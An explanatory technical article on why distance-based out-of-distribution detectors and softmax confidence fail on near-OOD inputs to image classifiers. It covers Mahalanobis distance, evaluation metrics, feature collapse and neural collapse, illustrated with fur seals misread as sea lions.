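# Why embedding distances miss near-out-of-distribution inputs, and why classifiers are confident about them

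## What is a near-out-of-distribution input, and how does a distance detector work?

ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs for training image classifiers, has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals. A classifier trained on it always outputs one of the same 1,000 labels, so it assigns one to a photograph of a fur seal too, most often "sea lion". Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the label. A detector runs alongside the classifier and scores how unfamiliar each input is. If the score passes a threshold, the system can decline to answer, switch to a safe state or call a person.

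This hardly works for the fur seal. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) paired a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with a distance detector, which failed to flag 98% of the paper's photographs of Galápagos fur seals. Yet a similar network trained with fur seals as a separate class identified them correctly in 92% of the photographs and labeled only 6% as sea lions. So the photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart in most cases, but that information is lost or goes unused somewhere between the pixels and the detector's decision.

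### The classifier in two parts

Almost the whole of a modern classifier is a *feature extractor*. It turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, which researchers call the *embedding* or simply the features; in one common image model the vector has 1,024 numbers. What remains is a single linear layer. For each class $c$ it holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and from these it computes a raw score, the *logit* $w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

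$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f(x) + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'}^\top f(x) + b_{c'})}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 5 for sea lion, 2 for otter and 1 for beaver. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The largest, 94%, is the *softmax confidence*. Papers call it MSP, for maximum softmax probability, when they use it as a detection score.

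The formula assigns no probability to "none of these", because the probabilities of the known classes sum to one for any input. They depend only on the differences between logits, so an image with logits of −5, −8 and −9 would also be classified as a sea lion with 94% probability.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same kind of source and the same classes as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution. This definition is very broad, so researchers distinguish two kinds of shift. Under a *covariate shift*, the input looks different but still belongs to a known class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still label as a dog. Another example, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*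 (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is a change from handwritten to typed characters. Under a *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a new class, so none of the available labels is right. Standard detection benchmarks cover only semantic shift, and "OOD" without qualification usually means an input that belongs to none of the training classes.

Zhang and colleagues also define OOD formally, using distributions over pairs of an input and its true label. A second distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the first has practically none. A photograph of a fur seal could therefore be OOD even if it looked exactly like a photograph of a sea lion, because the training distribution never pairs that photograph with the label "fur seal". The detector can't use this difference because it receives only the photograph, not the label.

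Deciding which images are OOD requires care. Bitterwolf and colleagues require that the image contain no object from any training class, not even in the background. They interpret class names broadly, so a Sumatran orangutan counts as ID because "orangutan" is one of the names of an ImageNet class, even though the scientific name attached to that class covers only the Bornean species. A northern elephant seal is OOD because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion. A supposedly OOD test set that contains training classes suffers from *contamination*. This can happen because the categories overlap, as with the test category "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay", or because a known object is in the image by accident. One test photograph of a flying fox also had oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which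 the benchmark would have counted against it. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark would have counted in its favour.

### Near and far

In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) call out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs *near-OOD* when their distribution is "meaningfully similar" to the training distribution, and *far-OOD* when the two are unrelated. In their example of a system that detects disease, a patient with an unusual combination of conditions is near-OOD, while input from a completely broken sensor is far-OOD. The system will receive near-OOD inputs like this patient more often.

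Because resemblance is vague, they also proposed a number for it, the *confusion log probability* (CLP). One takes the training classes and the outside classes together and trains several classifiers on all of them, with the correct labels. Then one shows these classifiers fresh images from the outside classes and records how much probability they still put on the original training classes:

$$\mathrm{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in C_{\mathrm{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

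Here $D$ is the set of fresh outside images, $C_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the set of training classes, and $c_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $x$, averaged over the classifiers. A value close to zero means the outside images are near the training classes. Winkens and colleagues used five classifiers. They took the training classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck, and the outside classes from the related set CIFAR-100. Leopards scored −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. These scores are natural logarithms, so the classifiers on average assigned about 15% of their probability to the ten training classes for leopard images and about 0.5% for oak tree images.

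CLP can be used to grade a test set but not to detect outside inputs, because calculating it requires labelled examples of the classes that a detector has to catch without having seen them. It also depends on which dataset is used for training. With CIFAR-100 for training and CIFAR-10 outside, the outside classes score between −4.5 and −2.6, all fairly near. With the datasets swapped, the scores range from −7.4 to −0.8, a mixture of near and far. The scale is continuous, so any threshold between near and far is a choice. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) sets it at 6.5, ignoring the minus sign, which corresponds to a confusion probability of about 0.15%. The better-informed network called 6% of the fur seal photographs sea lions, which would translate to a CLP of roughly −2.8. This comparison is loose, because CLP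 uses an average probability rather than a count of wrong labels, but it puts the fur seal well on the near side of the threshold.

The meaning of "near" varies. ImageNet's thousand classes make resemblance hard to define, so Zhang and colleagues call a test set near if detectors do poorly on it and far if they do better.

### The Mahalanobis detector

The detector that failed to flag the fur seals goes back to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It works on a trained classifier without changing it. It describes where the training data lie in the embedding space and measures how far a new embedding is from them. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, still count methods of this family among the most effective at ImageNet scale.

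The first step is to run all the training images through the feature extractor and average the embeddings of each class. The result is the class's *centroid*:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, and $N_c$ the number of training images in class $c$.

Next comes the spread of the data around the centroids. The detector computes one covariance matrix for all the classes together:

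$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

where $N$ is the total number of training images. This matrix records how much the embeddings vary in each direction once one has subtracted the centroid of their class. A separate matrix for each class would be more flexible, and Winkens and colleagues do fit one per class, but it asks a lot of the data. A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has more than half a million distinct entries, and ImageNet supplies only about 1,200 images per class to estimate them from. Pooling the classes gives 1.2 million images for a single matrix. The price is an assumption that every class has the same shape.

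For a new input $x$ the detector then computes the *Mahalanobis distance* to each centroid and keeps the smallest:

$$\mathrm{MD}_c(x) = \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big), \qquad s(x) = \min_c \mathrm{MD}_c(x)$$

(Statistics textbooks define the distance as the square root of this quantity. Detection papers omit the root, which doesn't change the ranking of inputs.) Unlike ordinary distance, the formula includes the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives more weight to gaps in directions where the training data vary little. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the formula as a sum over directions, $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$, where $l_d$ is how far the embedding lies from the centroid along direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training data along that direction. A gap of 2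 adds 1 to the total in a direction with variance 4, but adds 16 in a direction with variance 0.25.

The last step is to choose a threshold $T$. We compute $s(x)$ for a set of ID images and set $T$ so that 95% of the scores fall below it. The detector then rejects any later input that scores above $T$. This fixes the false alarm rate on ID inputs at about 5%, but it doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector accepts, because we choose $T$ without using any OOD images.

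Why should a distance of this form be the right one? Lee and colleagues start from a fact about Gaussian distributions, the multidimensional bell curves. Suppose that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and shared covariance $\Sigma$, and that class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the data. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the joint probability of an embedding $z$ and class $c$ is then

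$$-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;+\; \log\beta_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over classes to get each class's probability. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, so Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give exactly a softmax classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. Lee and colleagues reason in the other direction and propose that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians.

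The features might be Gaussian, but a softmax layer also suits many non-Gaussian arrangements, so its suitability doesn't show that they are. In the supporting experiments on three image datasets, assigning each test image to its nearest centroid by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer. This is good evidence that the centroids and the covariance separate the known classes, but weaker evidence about the outer edges of each class, where the threshold lies.

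The original method also nudged each input slightly to shrink its distance before measuring that distance, which helps separate ID from OOD inputs, and it combined distances from several layers of the network. Researchers have since moved to using only the embedding just before the logits, as Müller and Hein note. Ren and colleagues proposed a variant, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, $\mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x)$, where $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class.

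A nearest-neighbour detector stores the training embeddings instead of fitting a Gaussian to them, and scores an input by its distance to the closest ones. Some versions first scale every embedding to length one, so the distance depends only on the angle between embeddings.

### Scoring a detector

The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ID input. Suppose three sea lions (ID) have distances of 10, 12 and 20, and two fur seals (OOD) have distances of 15 and 25. The fur seal has the larger distance in five of the six possible pairs of one fur seal and one sea lion, because 15 is larger than 10 and 12, and 25 is larger than all three sea lion distances. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 83%. A detector that guessed at random would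 get 50%.

The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working system has to pick one. The *miss rate at 95%* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If 150 out of 200 fur seals fall below that threshold, the miss rate is 75%. The threshold can be set the same way for any score. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example with softmax confidence in which the threshold was 38% for both networks they compared, so an image was accepted if the classifier assigned at least 38% to its top class.

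A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many out-of-distribution inputs. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers, which are far-OOD. The plain Mahalanobis distance on the final features had an AUROC of 93.9% but missed 45% of the house numbers. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 89.9% and missed 68%. Adding both extra parts of the method reduced the Mahalanobis miss rate to under 4%, but Lee and colleagues had tuned the settings for that result on a sample of house numbers.

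Papers disagree about which inputs count as "positive", which changes the meaning of the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", or FPR@95. Lee and colleagues, Bitterwolf and colleagues, and Müller and Hein treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the miss rate just described. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95, taken literally, is the share of *ID* inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. For example, suppose a detector is tested on 100 images of each kind. At a threshold of 30, it accepts 95 ID images and 40 OOD images, so FPR@95 is 40% under the first convention. To catch 95 of the OOD images, the threshold has to drop to 12, where the detector also rejects 70 ID images, so FPR@95 is 70% under the second convention. The AUROC is the same under both.

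### Two kinds of confidence, two kinds of boundary

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues and Ren and colleagues call the negative of the Mahalanobis distance a "confidence score", but this score is not the probability that the classifier assigns to its label. That probability, the softmax confidence, reflects which of the known classes fits best, whereas the distance reflects whether the input is familiar at all. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish *label uncertainty* from *OOD uncertainty*, and they stress that one can be high while the other is low.

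Each of the two quantities has its own boundary. The *decision boundary* is the surface on which two known classes are equally probable. The *outer edge* of a class is the surface beyond which the detector rejects an embedding as out-of-distribution. A toy case with a one-number embedding shows that the two boundaries are largely unrelated. Suppose dogs centre on −3 and sea lions on +3, both with variance 1 and equally common. The Gaussian calculation above gives "sea lion" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-6z})$ at position $z$, so the decision boundary lies at 0. A detector that accepts 95% of the training data accepts squared distances up to 3.84, which for sea lions means positions from about 1.0 to 5.0.

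The classifier is evenly split on an image at 0, and the detector rejects it because its squared distance is 9. The detector also rejects an image at 10, which is far outside the training data at a squared distance of 49. But the classifier is almost certain that this image is a sea lion, more certain than it is at the sea lions' own centre. This happens because the term that cancelled in the derivation was the one that grew with distance from both centres, so the softmax does not contain it. Familiar inputs can also be ambiguous. If the two centres were at −1 and +1, an image at 0 would be ordinary training data but equally likely to belong to either class.

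A fur seal at 3.5 would have a squared distance of 0.25 from the centre of the sea lions, which is closer than most sea lions are. The classifier would give it a probability above 99.99% of being a sea lion. Given that embedding, the detector and the classifier would both inevitably be wrong.

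## Why do unfamiliar inputs land close to a known class?

That example placed the fur seal at 3.5 by assumption. Real networks often do much the same, because training doesn't require them to learn a feature that separates fur seals from sea lions. The only other mammals with flippers among ImageNet's classes are the dugong, the grey whale and the killer whale, and none of them has a coat of fur. "Furry, with flippers" is therefore enough to identify a sea lion, and it also describes a fur seal.

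### What training rewards

Training lowers a loss, $L = -\log P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss depends on the embedding only through the logits, so we can work out which way it pulls. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)} = \sum_c \big(P(c \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[c=y]\big)\, w_c$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The brackets add up to zero, so the pull is always a combination of differences between the classes' weight vectors. Three classes have only two independent differences. ResNet-18, a small and common image network, produces embeddings of 512 numbers, and at any moment a three-class loss pulls them directly in just 2 of the 512 directions.

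Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that the unused directions receive little gradient, and that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, discourages the network from using capacity on them. But because the earlier layers contribute to every direction at once, the unused ones may still carry some trace of an animal's coat or muzzle by accident.

A thousand classes can have up to 999 independent differences between them, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet's thousand classes can therefore use every direction in its embedding, but it can still lack fine details that aren't needed to tell any two of those classes apart.

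Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, illustrate the problem with two input features. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ follow a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from an occasional random flip. The best possible classifier ignores $x_2$. An input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$ lies a thousand standard deviations from the training data, but a feature extractor that has dropped $x_2$ gives it the same embedding as an ordinary input with $x_1 = 1$.

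Whether the network should ignore an unfamiliar value of $x_2$ depends on what $x_2$ measures. If it is a medical measurement, someone should look at the patient. If it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The labels are the same in both cases, so training on them can't teach the network which case it is in.

### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues produced the same effect with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Fur, eyes or legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have all three. When Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings along the two directions of greatest variance,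 the dogs covered almost the same area as the cats.

An AUROC near chance may mean that the embedding doesn't encode any difference between dogs and cats, or that the difference lies in the 510 directions the plot leaves out, where the distance gives it too little weight. The plot supports the first explanation but can't prove it.

The choice of classes also makes this an extreme case. A network that was never trained to distinguish one furry animal from another will learn little about how they differ, whereas ImageNet contains many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat. It would take a separate test to show whether networks trained on ImageNet lose such differences too.

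### How much difference do ImageNet embeddings keep?

Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1K: ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-50, and the vision transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. They used out-of-distribution images from three collections. ImageNet-OOD draws on classes from the larger ImageNet-21K that do not overlap with the thousand training classes. Textures contains images of surfaces and patterns, and iNaturalist contains nature photographs.

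For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, called the Oracle, to separate the embeddings of ImageNet images from those of outside images. Unlike an ordinary detector, the Oracle is trained on examples of the outside images. They then measured its AUROC on held-out images.

Even the Oracle could not cleanly separate known from outside inputs on the harder datasets. In a wider comparison, its error on ImageNet-OOD (one minus the AUROC) was still above 5% for the largest network, a version of DINOv2, which learns from a huge collection of unlabeled images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible because no feature-based method can correctly detect outside inputs whose features are indistinguishable from those of known inputs.

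That last statement is true, but the Oracle's error doesn't measure how many such inputs there are. If $p_{\mathrm{in}}(z)$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}(z)$ are the densities of known and outside embeddings, the best possible score for an embedding $z$ is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{out}}(z)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(z)}$$

No other score computed from $z$ alone can have a higher AUROC than this ratio. A linear classifier ranks inputs the same way in special cases, such as when both groups are single Gaussians with the same covariance, but a thousand ImageNet classes do not form a single Gaussian.

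The toy embedding from the previous section, with dogs around −3 and sea lions around +3, shows how badly a linear test can perform. If we add a new class centred on 0, also with variance 1, a linear score can only rank the inputs from left to right or the reverse. Half the known inputs lie on each side of the new class, so the linear score's AUROC is 50%. Using distance to the nearest centroid as the score raises the AUROC to about 93%. By the Oracle's measure, half of the error would be irreducible, yet an ordinary distance detector removes most of it without using any examples of the new class.

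In practice, the Oracle beat the best of six standard detectors on every network in the wider comparison. A linear classifier like the Oracle has far more ways to separate inputs in hundreds of dimensions than in one, so its score is a useful benchmark. It is not the best possible score, because more training examples or a curved boundary might lower the error further.

Some outside images actually show training classes, and this contamination also inflates the error. For example, Textures has a category "honeycombed", and "honeycomb" is an ImageNet class. Suppose a share $q$ of the outside images are contaminated and look like any other pictures of the training classes. A perfect detector would then rank those images at chance and all the others correctly, for an AUROC of $1 - q/2$. If one image in ten is contaminated, the AUROC is 95%. The missing 5 points would count as irreducible error,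 although the detector would be right to accept the contaminated images. The 5% that remained for the largest network is small enough that contamination could explain it, if known objects appear in the backgrounds of ImageNet-OOD images.

The Oracle can also make embeddings look better than they are. It is trained on examples from the same collection it is tested on, so it can learn the collection's general look, such as the close framing of texture photographs. Its score also pools all the classes, so an AUROC of 95% for a whole collection is possible even if the embeddings of a few species completely overlap those of a known one. Testing whether an embedding separates fur seals from sea lions would require training a probe on those two animals alone.

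The error also belongs to the chosen features and not to the photographs, as the network trained with a fur seal class showed.

### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues coined the term *feature collapse* for when a network maps out-of-distribution inputs to the same embeddings as in-distribution ones. Their classifier assigns an input to the nearest class centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as its measure of uncertainty. Training pulls each known example towards its own centroid and away from the others, but does not constrain where other inputs are embedded. Requiring the network to be smooth is not enough to prevent collapse, since a function that gives every input the same embedding is also smooth.

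*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the process with a drawing. The training data are two round clouds of points on a plane, one for each class, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An ordinary network maps the whole plane onto a line. One marked point, well away from both clouds in the input, lands on top of one of the classes, so no measure of distance along the line could flag it as unfamiliar.

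The same work tested classifiers whose confidence is supposed to fall with distance from the training data. One of them, trained on CIFAR-10, classified CIFAR-10 images with 93.6% accuracy but had an AUROC of 49.8% for distinguishing them from house numbers. The AUROC was 95.9% for a version whose feature extractor approximately preserved distances between inputs. The same change raised a second classifier's AUROC from 87.6% to 95.8%.

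These comparisons exaggerate the effect of collapse on an ordinary classifier, because the versions with and without the constraint used different architectures and the training objective contained a term that itself rewards aligned embeddings. House numbers are also far-OOD. Collapse can evidently place inputs near a known class even when they look nothing like the training data, but inputs that resemble a known class need much less collapse to land there. Two photographs of different seals may be closer to begin with than two photographs of sea lions taken from different angles, so there is little distance to preserve.

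More recently, *Beyond the Class Subspace* studied networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. All the classes then share the same general look, which doesn't help tell them apart. The paper measures how many directions the embeddings use by their *effective rank*, $\exp(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i)$, where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$. If the variance were spread evenly over ten directions, the effective rank would be ten. ResNet-50 embeddings have 2,048 numbers, but for six of eight datasets their effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. For colon tissue, the effective rank was about 5. The other two datasets, photographs of rocks and of garbage, had very varied images within each class, and their embeddings used many more directions.

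*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that supervised training on one kind of image leaves the embedding with no information about the features that all the classes share. In the paper's own example, the detector misses 53% of handwritten digits, while a detector with no information would miss 95% at the same threshold. This suggests that the loss is far from complete in practice. The paper also extends its analysis to partial collapse, which is the realistic case.

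Yang and colleagues also found that outside inputs had more energy, on average, beyond the main class directions than known inputs did. This held in 28 of 30 training splits for the six strongly collapsed datasets and in all 10 splits for the other two. The difference had shrunk but not disappeared, and they explicitly do not claim that recovering it with a scoring rule is impossible.

However, wider training alone doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class. Using DINOv2 features, Yang and colleagues' detector missed 1.09% of inputs from a different kind of image, but 81.21% of inputs from unseen classes of the same kind. They attribute the second figure to the lack of class structure in features learned without labels. We can't tell from the miss rate whether the features failed to capture the difference between known and unseen classes or the detector gave that difference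 too little weight.

### Neural collapse

Feature collapse concerns where new inputs go. *Neural collapse* is a pattern in the training data themselves, and it appears late in training. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out its four parts:

- The embeddings of each class shrink towards their centroid, so the covariance within classes approaches zero.
- The centroids move to equal distances from their common mean, with equal angles between them. For $C$ classes the cosine of the angle is $-1/(C-1)$, so three centroids form an equilateral triangle.
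- Each class's weight vector in the last layer lines up with the direction of its centroid.
- Classification comes down to picking the nearest centroid.

Complete collapse rarely happens in practice. The full arrangement of centroids also needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, which ViT-B doesn't have for ImageNet's thousand classes.

None of the four parts covers where a new class will land, and that position determines whether tighter known classes make it easier to detect. For example, a fur seal might lie 0.5 from the sea lion centroid in a one-dimensional embedding where sea lions have variance 1. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.25, far below the threshold of 3.84, so the detector misses it. If training then shrinks the sea lions' standard deviation to 0.1 and the fur seal stays where it was, its squared distance rises to 25 and the detector catches it. If the fur seal instead moves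 to 0.05 from the centroid, its squared distance is still 0.25 and the detector still misses it.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found that stronger neural collapse went with better detection of out-of-distribution inputs. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, discouraging collapse in the main part of the network and forcing it in a small block before the classifier. With VGG17, the average miss rate over eight out-of-distribution datasets was 88% in the main part and 65% in the collapsed block.

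But the collapsed block's embeddings held less information about the new classes. When Harun and colleagues trained a fresh classifier to name those classes, it misclassified 66% of inputs using the collapsed block's embeddings and 42% using the main part's. So collapse had made outside inputs easier to reject on average while removing much of what distinguished them from one another. The detection score used the logits rather than a distance, and the average covers datasets that vary widely in how close they are to the known classes, so the result doesn't show that a fur seal became easier to detect.

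Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite effect. Adding a training term that pulls each class towards its centre lowered average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small study on CIFAR-10, and the outside images were house numbers, random noise and CIFAR-100 classes chosen for being unlike the known ones.

For networks with ordinary training, Kim and Yoon compared each image's distances to all the class centroids. Known images tended to lie close to one centroid and far from the rest, while outside images were not clearly closest to any one centroid. Kim and Yoon measured this contrast by the variance of an image's distances across the classes. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mean variance for known images exceeded the median variance for every outside dataset they tried. Most outside images evidently don't fall into a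 class, but the median doesn't describe the upper half of the variances, where one would expect to find the closest lookalikes.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, measured nearest-neighbour distances separately in the directions that dominate after neural collapse and in the remaining ones, then combined the two. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, this cut the miss rate on handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. The digits already differed from the training data, but larger variation in the dominant directions had hidden the difference.

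On NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from outside ImageNet's classes built by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the same change lowered the miss rate only from 42.5% to 40.5%. The two results come from different networks, and a better method might lower the miss rate further. Still, we would expect a small gain if embeddings often don't encode the difference between a lookalike and a known class.

### The familiarity hypothesis

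According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, a detector can catch a new object even when the network has no feature for what is new about it, because the detector mostly responds to the absence of familiar features. The hypothesis concerns detectors that use the largest logit as their score and reject an input when that logit is low. Many of the features that feed into a logit become active when a particular pattern is present in the image. An unknown object usually has fewer of the patterns that any known class needs, so even its largest logit tends to be low, and the detector rejects it.

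In a made-up example for the fur seal, suppose three features contribute to the sea lion logit, each with weight 1. A typical sea lion sits at the centroid, and every feature has variance 1.

| Photograph | Flippers | Dark wet fur | Muzzle | Logit | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sea lion | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Fur seal | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Swimming sea lion, only its head visible | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
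| Oak tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

The oak tree is easy to reject because it has none of the sea lion's features. The fur seal's slightly different muzzle lowers its logit by only one point, and its thicker coat has no effect because no feature responds to it. No threshold on the logit can reject the fur seal without also rejecting the swimming sea lion, whose flippers are hidden underwater. Embedding distance puts the four photographs in the same order.

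The more closely an animal resembles a known class, the fewer familiar features it lacks, and the weaker the signal that it is new. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls the result the "familiarity trap", in which models tend to mistake new categories for the training categories they closely resemble, and with high confidence. A second prediction is that a photograph containing a known animal will score high whatever other animal is in it. If a fur seal lies next to a sea lion, for example, the sea lion supplies all the expected features.

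Experiments support the central idea for networks trained on modest numbers of classes. New objects activate fewer features strongly than known objects do, and blurring a known object makes it much harder to tell from an unknown one. But the hypothesis describes what detectors mainly rely on and doesn't rule out features that respond to something new. A network that has learned to detect thick coats from dogs might also detect the fur seal's coat. That feature would have little effect on the sea lion logit if its weight were near zero, but a Mahalanobis distance would include it, and weight it heavily if sea lions varied little along that direction.

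The distance can also fail on inputs that should be easy to detect under the hypothesis, such as handwritten digits, which have none of the parts of an animal or a vehicle. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Peng and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance missed 100% of the digits, while a score based on all the logits missed about 0.01%. The digits' lack of familiar features showed up in the logits, so the embedding contained a usable difference that the distance failed to detect.

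## Why is the classifier confident about them?

For the handwritten digits, the logits reflected a difference that the distance did not. When a fur seal's embedding lands among the sea lions, however, the classifier's confidence is usually high too, so low confidence rarely gives a warning. We can use the Gaussian model behind the detector to explain why.

### From distance to confidence

Suppose again that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian with a shared covariance, and that all classes are equally common. The density of class $c$ at an embedding is then a constant times $\exp(-\mathrm{MD}_c/2)$. The constant is the same for every class, so it cancels:

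$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\mathrm{MD}_c(x)/2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\mathrm{MD}_{c'}(x)/2)}$$

The nearest class, $m$, has the highest probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its term gives the softmax confidence:

$$P(m \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq m} \exp\!\big(-(\mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_m(x))/2\big)}$$

This formula depends only on differences between distances, so adding 50 to every distance leaves the confidence unchanged. The detector's score is $\mathrm{MD}_m$ itself, so it rises by 50.

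Small differences in distance are enough for high confidence. With two classes, a difference of 5.9 gives 95% confidence. With a thousand classes, the difference must be 19.7 if the other 999 are equally far away. In an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the distance from a training image to its own centroid averages 1,024, because each direction contributes 1 on average. The classifier can therefore be 95% confident when the nearest class is only about 2% closer than the others.

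Real classification layers only approximate this formula, because training adjusts the weights to lower the loss and never computes a centroid or a covariance. Once every training image is classified correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the logits, which pushes confidence above what the Gaussians would justify.

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) inspected the last layers of several trained networks. The constants $b_c$ were small. The weight vectors had similar lengths and were spread at roughly equal angles, except that those for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in slightly similar directions. Equally common Gaussian classes with evenly spread centroids would produce much the same layer, so the formula is a reasonable guide to how confidence behaves, though not to its exact value.

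### Four combinations

Adding a second dimension to the earlier example of dogs and sea lions shows how the two signals can agree or disagree. Dogs are centred on (−3, 0) and sea lions on (3, 0), with the identity matrix as covariance, so the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary squared distance. In two dimensions, 95% of each class lies within a squared distance of 5.99, which serves as the threshold. For an embedding $(z_1, z_2)$, the distances to the two centres differ by $12 z_1$, so the probability of "sea lion" is $1/(1+e^{-6z_1})$, which does not depend on $z_2$.

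| Embedding | Centroids | Smallest distance | Detector | Confidence | What the input might be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1.5) | (−3, 0), (3, 0) | 2.5 | accepts | above 99.9% | A fur seal |
| (0, 1) | (−3, 0), (3, 0) | 10 | rejects | 50% | An object with few features of either class |
| (3, 10) | (−3, 0), (3, 0) | 100 | rejects | above 99.9% | An object with a sea lion's features and something no training image has |
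| (0, 0) | (−1, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | accepts | 50% | A known animal in a blurred photograph |

The fur seal's distance is 2.5 to the sea lion centre and 32.5 to the dog centre. About 29% of real sea lions lie further from the sea lion centre than the fur seal does. The difference of 30 between the two distances makes the classifier almost certain that the fur seal is a sea lion.

With these centroids, the confidence can't act as a second check on the detector. The accepted region around the sea lions is a disc of radius 2.45. Its edge comes closest to the dogs at $z_1 = 0.55$, where the confidence is 96%, so every embedding the detector accepts gets at least that confidence. An accepted embedding can only be ambiguous if the classes lie closer together, as in the last row of the table, but training tends to push them apart.

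The condition for this guarantee is harder to meet in a real embedding. In general, the number of standard deviations between centroids must be more than twice the square root of the threshold. In 1,024 dimensions the Gaussian threshold is about 1,100, so the centroids would have to be more than 66 standard deviations apart. Without that separation, the detector can accept an embedding that the classifier is unsure about.

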